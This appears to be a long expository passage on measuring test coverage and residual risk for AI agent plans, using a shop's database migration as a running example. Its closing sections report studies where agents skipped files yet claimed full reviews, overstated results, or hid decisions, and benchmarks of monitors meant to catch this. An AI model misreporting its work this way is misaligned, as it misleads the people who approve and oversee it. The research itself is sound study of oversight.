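Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the five dimensions, which is the fifth root of their product: (0.80 × 0.71 × 0.63 × 0.30 × 0.50)^(1/5) = 0.56. The ordinary average is close, at 0.59. But if the tests had included no extreme values, that dimension would score zero, and the geometric mean would fall to 0 while the ordinary average would still be 0.53. Bhardwaj chose the geometric mean so that high scores on other dimensions cannot hide a complete gap in one.

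The drawback of the zero is that an agent with four perfect dimensions and one zero scores the same as an agent that nobody has tested. The shop's four figures of 83%, 67%, 50% and 0% have an ordinary average of 50% and a geometric mean of 0%. The 0% is the better warning, but the manager would still need the separate figures to see that it comes from the email and the deletion.

The denominator for decision paths is an estimate, because nobody can list every path an agent might take. One of Bhardwaj's two estimation methods comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If testers observe d different paths, of which f₁ occurred once and f₂ occurred twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). In the example, ten paths with f₁ = 4 and f₂ = 2 give 10 + 16/4 = 14. If one more run reveals a new path, the testers have seen 11 paths, five of them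 once, and the estimate rises to 11 + 25/4 = 17.25. Coverage falls from 71% to 64% although they have done more testing. The fall is reasonable, since the new path is evidence that others remain unseen, but an approver who sees only the percentages could take it for a setback.

AgentAssay is for developers who run an agent many times, and some of its dimensions are not well suited to a single plan. For example, the shop's manager has no reason to worry about tools that the plan does not use.

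*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) counts written rules instead. A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task, such as working with spreadsheets. The researchers used a language model to turn each skill into rules of the form "when X, the agent shall Y", which people then corrected. One rule requires the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. The rule is covered only if the agent adds such values, and it then passes if the agent used formulas and fails if it didn't.

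The team applied this method to 87 benchmark tasks, with 202 skills and 4,283 different rules. Five combinations of agent and language model attempted each task three times and covered an average of 38.66% to 45.51% of the rules. Even successful runs covered only 50% to 61%. Success on a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent would follow the rest of its instructions.

A language model labeled the rules each run covered. In a sample of 359 cases, its labels matched human labels in 318 (88.58%), while two people's labels matched each other in 352, so differences of a few points between agents are hard to interpret. The denominator of the covered share also includes rules the agent had no reason to use on a given task. An approver would learn more from a share that counts only the rules that apply to the plan.

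*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage as a share of the request. In one example, a user asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty program leaves out the last requirement. Two ordinary tests run every line of this program and pass. A third test, with n = 7 and m = 5, runs no additional lines, so it is redundant by the measure of statement coverage, but it is the only one of the three that reveals the omission.

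To match tests with requirements automatically, Tambon and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. A program splits the request into separate requirements.
2. A language model judges whether a test fits the whole request. The program records the model's surprise, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the answer that the test fits.
3. The program repeats the judgment while shifting the model's attention towards one requirement.
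4. If the surprise falls by enough, the requirement counts as covered by that test. In symbols, the condition is H(test | requirement emphasised) − H(test | request) < τ, where H is the surprise and τ is a threshold of zero or less.

The researchers then collected 156 programs with faults that the existing tests had missed. They had a small language model write more tests, guided either by the lines that no test had run or by the requirements that no test had covered.

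| Set of problems | Faulty programs | Faults detected, guided by lines | Faults detected, guided by requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 16 (18.2%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 16 (23.5%) | 39 (57.4%) |

The paper's "30+% more faults" refers to percentage points. Guidance by requirements found more than twice as many faults as guidance by lines. Guidance by lines still found nine faults that guidance by requirements missed, so the two methods complement each other.

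Part of the gap may come from how the experiment presented the code. With guidance by lines, the language model was given the faulty program. Its tests triggered the fault in 54 and 35 programs but detected it in only 16 of each set, perhaps because the model often treated the faulty output as correct. The problems were also short programming exercises. The method needs access to the language model's inner workings, so it cannot be used with closed models.

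Counting requirements would help the shop only with those that someone has stated, which leaves out the erased customers.

### Tests of existing agent systems

An agent also contains a large amount of ordinary software, called the harness, which passes the model's requests to tools, manages its memory and limits what it may do. The older criteria apply directly to this software. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten widely used open-source agent systems, with particular attention to code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a proposed command and chooses the tool to run it.

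| Measure, for code that depends on the model | Average | Lowest (RD-Agent) | Highest (Kimi Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines run | 44.27% | 5.39% | 92.83% |
| Branches taken | 41.18% | 6.73% | 83.09% |
| Planted faults detected | 33.60% | 3.58% | 70.94% |

Kimi Code's tests ran 93% of these lines but missed 29% of the planted faults. Across the ten systems, about 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran, and about 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the fault.

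Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decision points in this code. Existing tests exercised every outcome at 26% of them, some outcomes at 25% and none at 50%. Coverage was better where inputs had a fixed format. Tests fully covered 38% of the decisions about tool calls but only 18% of those about recovering from errors. The shop's untested repair script is the same kind of gap. The researchers attribute Kimi Code's high coverage largely to reusable tools that let its developers simulate model responses, sequences of events and servers.

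Xiong and colleagues generated tests aimed at the untested code and found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the systems, 88 of them previously unknown. (The next section discusses whether higher coverage generally means fewer faults.) These figures describe the software that runs the agent, not how well anyone has checked a particular plan. But a plan that passes its rehearsal may still depend on harness code that nobody has tested.

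### Combining several checks

A plan usually goes through several checks, and their results cannot simply be added together. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a ledger that records what each check can establish and what remains open. Huang tried the ledger on 456 recorded runs of an agent serving simulated telecom customers, adding one check at a time.

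| Check added | What it examines | Runs flagged so far | Newly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | Whether the run reached the result the benchmark required | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | Whether the agent broke any of 19 rules from the company's policy and procedures | 391 | 160 |
| Support check | Whether information the agent had seen supported certain actions and claims | 401 | 10 |
| Warning monitor | Whether the run so far resembled runs that failed the outcome test | 407 | 6 |

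Two runs show why the extra checks were useful. In one, the agent read that the contract for a suspended phone line had ended, but reactivated the line anyway. The rule checker flagged this run, but the outcome test gave it full marks because the test required only that the agent hand the customer over to a human. In the other, the agent twice read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that plenty was left, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for $2. The agent broke none of the listed rules, because it had checked the customer's usage before the sale as required. The support check flagged the sale because the usage figures the agent had read contradicted the reason for selling more data.

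The total of 407 may include harmless runs, because the monitor's threshold allowed false alarms in up to 10% of runs and an action without support can turn out to be right. Huang also left a twentieth rule, about formatting, out of the count; the agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs. The checks were simplified versions of published methods, so the figures illustrate how the ledger works but are weak evidence of how accurate those methods are.

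The remaining 49 runs passed every check but may still not be compliant. Each check covers only particular failures, so any others would go unflagged. The 19 rules are one reading of the company's policy, which may contain other rules. The checks also relied on the company's records, so they could not detect that a contract had ended if its record was out of date. Only an independent review of those runs, or a check for a new kind of failure, could show more about them.

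Agreement between checks can also mislead. The outcome test flagged 231 runs and the monitor flagged 183. If the two were independent, they would have agreed on about 231 × 183 ÷ 456 = 93 runs, but they agreed on 161. Huang had trained the monitor on the outcome test's results, so it had learned to repeat those verdicts, including their omissions, and its agreement was not strong confirmation. The agent broke the rule against reactivating lines with ended contracts in 30 runs, and the monitor detected none of them. When Huang trained it on violations of that rule instead, it detected 22. Huang therefore counts checks that share labels (the verdicts used to train or define them) as one check. If the shop had another tool recount the records after step 5, the recount would also add little, because it would still miss swapped addresses and erased customers.

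The ledger has a row for each requirement. The row names the system to which the requirement applies and the evidence that would be enough to accept it. This could be a guarantee for every run, a set of test runs without a violation, or a limit on the probability of one. Each requirement then has one of three statuses:

- **Established:** the evidence meets the stated standard for that system. Seven of the 20 rules reached this status, because each applied in at least one of the 456 runs and the agent never broke it. The result covers only those runs.
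- **Addressed but not established:** an available check can examine the requirement, but the evidence falls short. The other 13 rules are here because the agent broke each of them at least once.
- **Unaddressed:** no available check can examine the requirement. One example is the rule about ended contracts when it refers to the contract's true state and not to the company's record of it.

The middle status covers both a check that found a violation and a check that nobody ran, so the ledger also records the reason.

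A requirement can have different statuses on different systems. For the agent as recorded, the rule against reactivating lines with ended contracts was addressed but not established. Huang then considered a version with a gate, a program that blocks any call that would break this rule before the call runs. For that version, the rule is established for every run, provided that all calls pass through the gate and the gate has the contract record. The gate would have blocked all 30 forbidden calls in the recordings. But Huang did not let the agent continue after a blocked call, so there is no evidence on whether the version with the gate follows the other rules. Under the ledger's rules, results for one version do not count for the other.

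The same limit applies to the shop's rehearsal on Monday's copy. A ledger for the plan could include these rows:

| Requirement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 runs without a fault on Monday's copy | Rehearsal | Established |
| Step 3 suits Thursday's database | The rehearsal used an older version | Addressed but not established |
| The repair script restores missing records | A rehearsal could test this, but the script never ran | Addressed but not established |
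| The email goes to the right customers | No check available | Unaddressed |
| Requirements that nobody has written down | None | Unaddressed |

Huang's ledger has a row like the last one, for rules missing from the list. The row doesn't identify those rules, but it keeps the list from looking complete. If the manager remembers on Thursday about the erased customers, their requirement gets its own row, and someone can search Monday's copy for the hidden records. The search would find them, so the requirement would become addressed but not established, with a violation as the reason.

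## How much risk can remain when coverage is high?

Coverage and the ledger show how much of a plan someone has checked. The shop's manager also needs to know the residual risk, which is the probability and severity of harm that remain after all checks have passed. A high coverage figure does not show how large this risk is, because a check can run a step without detecting a fault. Repeated rehearsals allow a direct estimate of how often a plan fails, but nobody has rehearsed the email or the deletion.

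### Coverage and fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined five large Java programs, the longest with 724,000 lines of code. They drew 1,000 random sets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) from each program's existing tests, for 31,000 sets in all. They then measured each set's coverage and the share of planted faults it detected.

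A larger set of tests usually covers more code and detects more faults simply because of its size. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation between coverage and faults detected twice, first across sets of all sizes and then only among sets of the same size. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if ranking the sets by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by faults detected, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

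| Program | Sets of all sizes | Sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents | 0.94 | 0.46 to 0.85 |
| Joda Time, which handles dates and times | 0.80 to 0.85 | About 0 |

The Apache POI figures show the share of all planted faults that the tests detected. Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share detected among faults in code that the tests ran, which measures how closely the tests examine the code they reach. This measure's correlation with coverage was generally below 0.4 when the number of tests was fixed. For one program, the correlation was negative (−0.35) even when the number of tests varied, so sets with more coverage tended to examine the code they reached less closely. Using a stricter kind of coverage than statement coverage made little difference. The researchers concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected parts of a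 program, but that a high level does not show that the tests are good.

Holmes later co-wrote a criticism of this method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It points out that coverage and the number of tests rise together, so fixing one necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. It also shows that a correlation can be low for purely arithmetical reasons. In one example, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect a particular compiler fault, and a random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23. Because almost every such set detects the fault, the results vary little, and even a perfect relationship between coverage and detection would give a correlation of only about 0.56. This limit matters most for studies that follow one real fault at a time, and less for Inozemtseva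 and Holmes, who counted thousands of planted faults.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then made a fairer comparison on 231 real faults. They built test sets by adding a test only if it increased coverage, and compared them with random sets of the same size. The sets guided by coverage were more likely to detect the fault. But many sets that detected a fault no longer did so after the team removed tests without lowering coverage. Coverage is therefore useful for deciding what to test next, but it is a poor measure of the remaining risk.

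Coverage of requirements has a similar limit. Tambon and colleagues found that, with three tests, full coverage of a request raised the chance of detecting a fault by 39 percentage points over no coverage on one set of problems. The gain was 15 points when a different language model measured the coverage, and both gains shrank as they added tests.

Data on released software are harder to interpret. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues compared 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. Complicated code is both harder to test and more likely to contain bugs, so a simple correlation can't isolate the effect of coverage. In *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026), Schulte, Fraser and Herbold planned to separate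 the effects of coverage and complexity in about 20 JavaScript and TypeScript projects, but they published the paper before collecting results.

### Tests that run a fault and pass it

An agent may write both a plan and its tests, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied a version of this problem by having 11 language models write about 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a corrected version.

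When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, the models whose tests covered more branches also detected more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. Among sets of tests written by the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, the correlation was weak in every comparison.

One method was supposed to report that two pieces of text are equal even if the program stores them in different formats, but a bug made it report that they were different. A model that read the buggy code wrote a test that counted the wrong answer as correct. The test ran the faulty line, so it added to coverage, and it passed because of the fault.

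*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured how many faults high-coverage tests find when language models write both the code and the tests. A test triggers a fault if the program gives a wrong output during the test, and detects the fault if it also rejects that output. Sets of tests with the highest available coverage triggered 33% of the faults for statement coverage and 39% for branch coverage, but detected only 1% to 2%. The researchers kept only the hardest fault for each task, so the rates for ordinary faults would be much higher. The gap between triggering and detecting is more useful than the rates themselves, and more coverage would not close it.

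The shop's rehearsal has such a gap, since step 5 passed even though the agent had copied the erased customers.

### The bound from zero failures

Another approach is to run the plan repeatedly and count the failures, without analyzing its individual steps. Suppose the shop makes 60 copies of its system at random moments over several weeks, rehearses the first eight steps on each, and sees no failure. The failure rate could still be above zero, since a plan that fails once in a hundred runs will often succeed 60 times in a row.

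If each run fails with probability p, one run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. As p rises, a clean record becomes less likely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 runs this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the shop would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 60 clean runs. For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

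| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The 4.9% figure is an upper bound, not a best guess. The true failure rate after 60 clean runs may be far lower, but the runs alone can't establish that. A single failure among the 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7%.

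The first row describes the shop's actual position. The agent rehearsed each of the eight steps once, which counts as one run of the sequence, not eight. On that evidence alone, the sequence could fail most of the time. The manager may have good reasons to expect better, such as experience with similar migrations, but those reasons come from outside the rehearsal.

Testing the steps separately would be less efficient than rehearsing the whole sequence. Huang shows that upper bounds for several requirements can be added, whether or not the failures are independent. However, the chances of each bound being wrong must be added too. If the shop ran each of the eight steps 60 times on its own, the combined bound would be 8 × 4.9%, or 39%, and the confidence could be as low as 60%. Sixty rehearsals of the whole sequence give a bound of 4.9% at 95% confidence, and they also test how the steps work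 together.

### Runs that are not independent

The formula assumes that each run is an independent sample of the conditions the plan will meet. Repeating Monday's rehearsal 60 times on the same copy would violate this assumption, and the 60 results would provide little more information than the first.

Huang's 456 recorded runs are a milder case, because they came from 114 tasks with four attempts at each. The agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call in a message. Four attempts at the same task start from the same customer with the same fault, so they tend to go the same way. Huang therefore counted tasks instead of runs and obtained a bound on the violation rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/114), or about 2.6%. Treating all the runs as independent would have given 1 − 0.05^(1/456), or 0.66%. If the attempts at a task always ended alike, that calculation would overstate the amount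 of evidence by a factor of four.

The bound also applies only to failures that the check can detect. Huang calls the rest the "missing compliance term":

Chance of a violation ≤ chance that the check reports a failure + chance of a violation that the check passes

Clean runs limit only the first part of the sum. If the shop rehearsed the migration 3,000 times and the record counts matched every time, it would show that a mismatch is rare. But every rehearsal would also have copied the erased customers, and the counts would still have matched.

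### Very small failure rates

A failure rate of 4.9% may be acceptable for building a search index, but not for deleting the only complete copy of a customer database. Since the bound is roughly 3/n after n clean runs, each tenfold reduction requires ten times as many runs. Showing that a migration fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 clean runs. If each rehearsal run lasts an hour, the testing would take almost three and a half years of continuous running, or six weeks on 30 copies at once.

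The problem is far worse for aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one such system would wait about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 systems running in parallel, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

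Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The shop's migration happens only once, but each rehearsal has to copy and load a whole database. The shop would also need a quick and reliable way to judge whether each result was right.

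Risk can remain even when developers fix faults as they appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed a command and control system that its developers repaired after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each repair removes less risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

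A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without failure. The same applies if the shop's agent corrects step 3 on Thursday to include the delivery notes column. Any number of clean rehearsals before that change would be evidence about the old plan.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that testers can simulate far more operation now that computing is much cheaper than it was in 1993. But they add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test environment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. The lowest failure rate that testing can support depends on the system, the budget and the confidence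 required. Combining testing with other evidence, such as a proof or a record of similar systems, can support a stronger claim than testing alone, though in 1993 they concluded that even the combination fell short of what some systems required.

### Outcomes that nobody has seen yet

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each rehearsal failed, but the variety of outcomes is also informative. If 60 rehearsals all ended in one of three familiar ways, a surprise on the next run is less likely than if many of them ended in a way that occurred only once.

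The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number. Alan Turing developed it with the statistician I. J. Good while they were breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. It is the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs:

Chance that the next run has a new outcome ≈ f₁ ÷ n

If six of the shop's 60 rehearsals each ended in an outcome that no other rehearsal shared, the next run has about a 6 ÷ 60 = 10% chance of an outcome that nobody has seen. This is because someone who had seen all but one of the rehearsals would find the outcome of the remaining one new only if it was one of those six, which make up 10% of the total.

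*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this estimate from ecology to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that generates large numbers of test inputs, often at random. Böhme treats each input as an observed animal, and what it can reveal about the program, such as a newly reached branch, as its species. When new species become rare, further testing of the same kind is unlikely to find much.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the estimate to put an upper limit on risk. If no input has caused an error so far, an error would be a new species, so the chance that the next input causes an error can't exceed the chance that it reveals a new species. In the shop's case, the estimated chance of a failure on the next rehearsal is at most 10%.

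Most unseen outcomes may be harmless. The next rehearsal might build the search indexes in an unusual order, or export the records successfully after a lost connection, and neither would hurt the shop. The six unusual rehearsals all succeeded. The estimate counts a harmless new outcome the same as the loss of half the records, so 10% is a ceiling on new kinds of failure rather than a forecast of them.

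The figure also depends on what counts as a different outcome. If the shop recorded each rehearsal's duration to the millisecond, all 60 outcomes would probably be unique and the estimate would be 100%. If it recorded only "passed" or "failed", all 60 would be alike and the estimate would be zero. Zero would be too reassuring, because the bound from 60 clean runs is still 4.9%. The Good-Turing formula gives a single estimate without a safety margin, so it can supplement the bound but not replace it.

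The previous section's method for counting unseen decision paths also relies on things that testers saw only once, but it estimates how many kinds remain unseen, while Good-Turing estimates how often those kinds will occur. A plan could have hundreds of unseen outcomes that together occur in one run in a thousand. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful to an approver who is about to run a plan once.

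### Weighting the gap by consequence

Unlike these estimates, expected loss accounts for the cost of a failure. It is the sum of each failure's probability times its cost. The probabilities and costs below are invented.

| Part of the plan | Chance of failure per step | Cost of a failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rehearsed steps | 1% | $1,000 | $80 |
| Two steps with only the command text checked | 5% | $1,000 | $100 |
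| Email to 40,000 customers | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Deletion of the old database | 2% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | | | $41,180 |

The two steps that nobody examined are only a sixth of the plan's steps, but they account for $41,000 of the $41,180, or more than 99%.

The table also shows where more checking would reduce the expected loss most. If the agent rehearsed steps 9 and 10 and their chance of failure fell to 1%, rehearsal coverage would rise from 67% to 83%, but the expected loss would fall by only $80. Halving the chance of a wrong deletion would reduce the expected loss by $20,000 and might leave coverage unchanged. Halving the cost of a wrong deletion, for example by keeping a separate copy of the most valuable records, would have the same effect.

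The 1% chance of failure for the rehearsed steps is a guess that one rehearsal can't support, but that hardly matters here. Even if all ten rehearsed or text-checked steps were certain to fail, they would cost $10,000, less than a quarter of the expected loss from the other two. If the risk of a wrong deletion were 0.1% instead of 2%, the deletion would contribute $2,000 to the expected loss, and the two unexamined steps would still make up 94% of the total.

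The total is much less certain. No test result supports the 2% for the deletion, because without any runs the upper bound on its failure rate is 100%. The figure has to come from judgment or from records of similar deletions. Even sixty clean rehearsals would leave an upper bound of 4.9%, which allows an expected loss of about $97,000. Lowering the bound enough to limit the expected loss to $1,000 would take roughly 6,000 clean rehearsals. When a failure would be this expensive, reducing its cost is usually easier than showing that it is rare enough.

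Expected losses can be added even if the steps do not fail independently, but each probability must then account for the other steps. The 2% for the deletion, for example, depends on whether steps 4 and 9 worked. In the shop's plan, 2% is far too low, because deleting the old database will destroy the delivery notes unless somebody notices the missing column.

The expected loss also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A 2% chance of losing $2 million has the same expected loss as a certain bill of $40,000, but the shop might survive the bill and not the $2 million loss. The manager therefore needs to see the largest possible loss alongside the expected one.

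### When the rehearsal differs from the live system

All of these methods use the rehearsal as a substitute for the live system. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that test results predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use, and that nobody could yet use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

The welcome vouchers, which the marketing service will send only on the live system, show what can go wrong. If each voucher is worth $5 and a fifth of 40,000 customers use theirs, the shop will certainly lose $40,000.

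| Method | What the shop has to assume | Result for step 4, which sets off the vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The step does the same things on the copy as on the live system | Covered |
| Zero-failure bound, after 60 clean rehearsals | The live run is one more draw from the same conditions | Failure rate of at most 4.9% |
| Good-Turing estimate | The copy can produce every outcome that the live system can | No sign of vouchers among the outcomes |
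| Expected loss | The list includes every costly event, with a realistic probability | $10 |

More rehearsals on the same kind of copy would improve the second figure but would not fix the error. A partial mismatch also limits how low the bound can go. Suppose one live migration in ten meets conditions that no copy reproduces, such as an employee adding records during the export, and nobody knows what happens then. In the worst case, all of those migrations fail, so the bound after 60 clean rehearsals becomes 0.9 × 4.9% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 14%. More rehearsals cannot bring it below 10%.

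The shop can learn more by making the rehearsal more realistic than by repeating it. It could connect the copy to a stand-in marketing service that logs requests without sending anything, and have someone add records while the export runs. It could also load 100 customers into the live database first. At the same rate of use, the unwanted vouchers would cost about $100, and the shop would discover the problem before it loaded the other 39,900.

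## Can the agent's own account of what it checked be relied on?

The shop's manager has only the agent's statement in the plan as evidence that it rehearsed eight steps. If the agent had rehearsed five steps and written eight, the manager would calculate 67% coverage when the true figure was 42%. The agent that did the work often also writes the coverage statement, so the statement can contain the agent's mistakes about its own work.

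A program can usually count what the agent examined from its trace, without relying on the agent's own account. Several studies from 2026 compare coverage measured this way with the coverage agents report, and the two often differ.

### Reviews that agents did not finish

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a suite of five review tasks. An agent has to audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of a cloud system, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, or plan a software team's work from its backlog. In each task, the agent has 100 to 519 files to review and has to write a one-page brief at the end. The researchers did not break any tools or withhold any files, and the prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped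 its review.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. This gave 1,140 runs. To measure coverage, a program listed the lines that occur in only one file. It counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of a tool used by the agent or its subagents. A language model then compared the agent's final message and brief with the list of touched files and sorted the incomplete reviews into three groups.

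The tasks also contained 15 planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. The last column shows how often the agents failed to report them.

| Verdict | Meaning | Runs | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | The agent saw at least one line of every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Admission | The agent skipped files and disclosed that its review was partial | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
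| Omission | The agent skipped files and neither disclosed this nor explicitly claimed a full review | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | The agent skipped files but claimed to have read them | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it fails to mention the unopened files or explicitly overclaims, and 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. All of Opus 5's misleading reports were explicit overclaims, while Grok-4.6 seldom claimed a full review but didn't mention the unopened files in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs. An approver therefore can't assume that an agent finished because its report makes no false claim.

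Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. The main reason is that agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. An admission is not a sign of a better review, but readers can learn from it that someone still has to look at the rest.

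Smyth and colleagues also tested whether delegation helps. Six models did the same tasks under two instructions, one requiring subagents and the other prohibiting them, with 600 runs for each.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading, among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |
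| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Requiring the agent to use subagents made a misleading report less likely overall, because more reviews were complete. But when a gap remained, the agent was less likely to disclose it, possibly because the main agent relies on its subagents' summaries. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### Two reports on the same 240 proofs

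In one run of the proof review, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened only 21 of the 240 files, read 2% of the lines and found none of the three planted errors. Yet it wrote that it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files" against a seminar's minutes and the procedural rules. A reader deciding whether to sign off the proofs would probably assume that the agent had examined them all. The judging model classed the run as an omission, because "cross-checked" is too vague to count as an explicit claim of having read every file.

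Claude Opus 5 also left most of the proofs unopened in one of its runs, but its report was far more useful. It wrote that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and the trace confirmed that it had opened all 74. It found two of the three errors. It also gave the number read in each of three folders and described 113 unread proofs in the largest folder as "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A mathematician could start with those 113 files. The report did not state that another 53 were unread in a smaller folder, so the reader had to work that out from the figure "5 of 58".

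An account can also mislead even when every number in it is correct. In the release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and the agent had opened only 136 of them. The shop's agent could similarly write that all twelve commands had passed a syntax check. The email command would pass that check even if it would send the email to the wrong 40,000 people.

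### How far these results apply

The figure of 67.9% understates how many reviews were incomplete, because a file counts as touched once the agent has read a single line of it. One run of GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of the lines. Only 19.3% of all runs read every line that the program could track.

The verdicts are less certain than the file counts because a language model assigned them. When Smyth and colleagues had the model judge each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs. The model is therefore consistent, but it could still be systematically biased.

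The tasks also differ from an approval decision. The agents reviewed files instead of planning actions, and the researchers chose large collections because smaller ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. An agent may find it easier to keep track of twelve steps than of 240 proofs. The benchmark shows that agents can give a false account of what they checked without any pressure to do so, but it does not give an error rate for plans like the shop's.

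*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in everyday programming work. Of 435 reports sampled from recorded sessions with real developers, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection of claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

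Many of these claims began with a real check. One agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version. Another tested a plugin with a simulated client and told the user it would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. The shop's agent would make both mistakes if it wrote on Thursday that "the migration works" based on Monday's rehearsal.

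Reports also leave out most of what an agent did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final messages with their traces in 5,115 sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. Any readable summary has to omit a lot, so the low share is not itself a fault. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the trace, which is more worrying for an approver. The comparison used only six broad types of action, so it can't show that any particular claim was false. It does suggest that if the shop's agent had planned to rehearse step 7 and skipped it, its account might still list the rehearsal.

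### Choices that the agent never put to the user

A coverage statement can be accurate about every listed check and still hide a decision the approver would have wanted to make. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether other language models, acting as monitors, can find such decisions. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 examples:

- **SpecGAP:** The researchers deleted several requirements from a project's documentation. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text no longer specifies.
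- **SilentSwap:** They changed five behaviours in a program so that it contradicts its documentation but still passes its existing tests. In an illustrative case, a program that should score only exact answers as correct starts to accept similar ones.
- **FeedbackTrace:** They took real programming sessions and cut each one off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor has to identify that decision from the earlier record.

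FeedbackTrace is the closest to the manager's position. Judges scored, from 0 to 1, how well the decision each monitor named matched the correct one. The eight monitors scored between 0.26 and 0.51, even though the prompt told them every example contained such a decision. Sun and colleagues then organised each record into a graph linking the user's demands to the agent's actions and responses. This raised most monitors' scores, but the best was still only 0.52.

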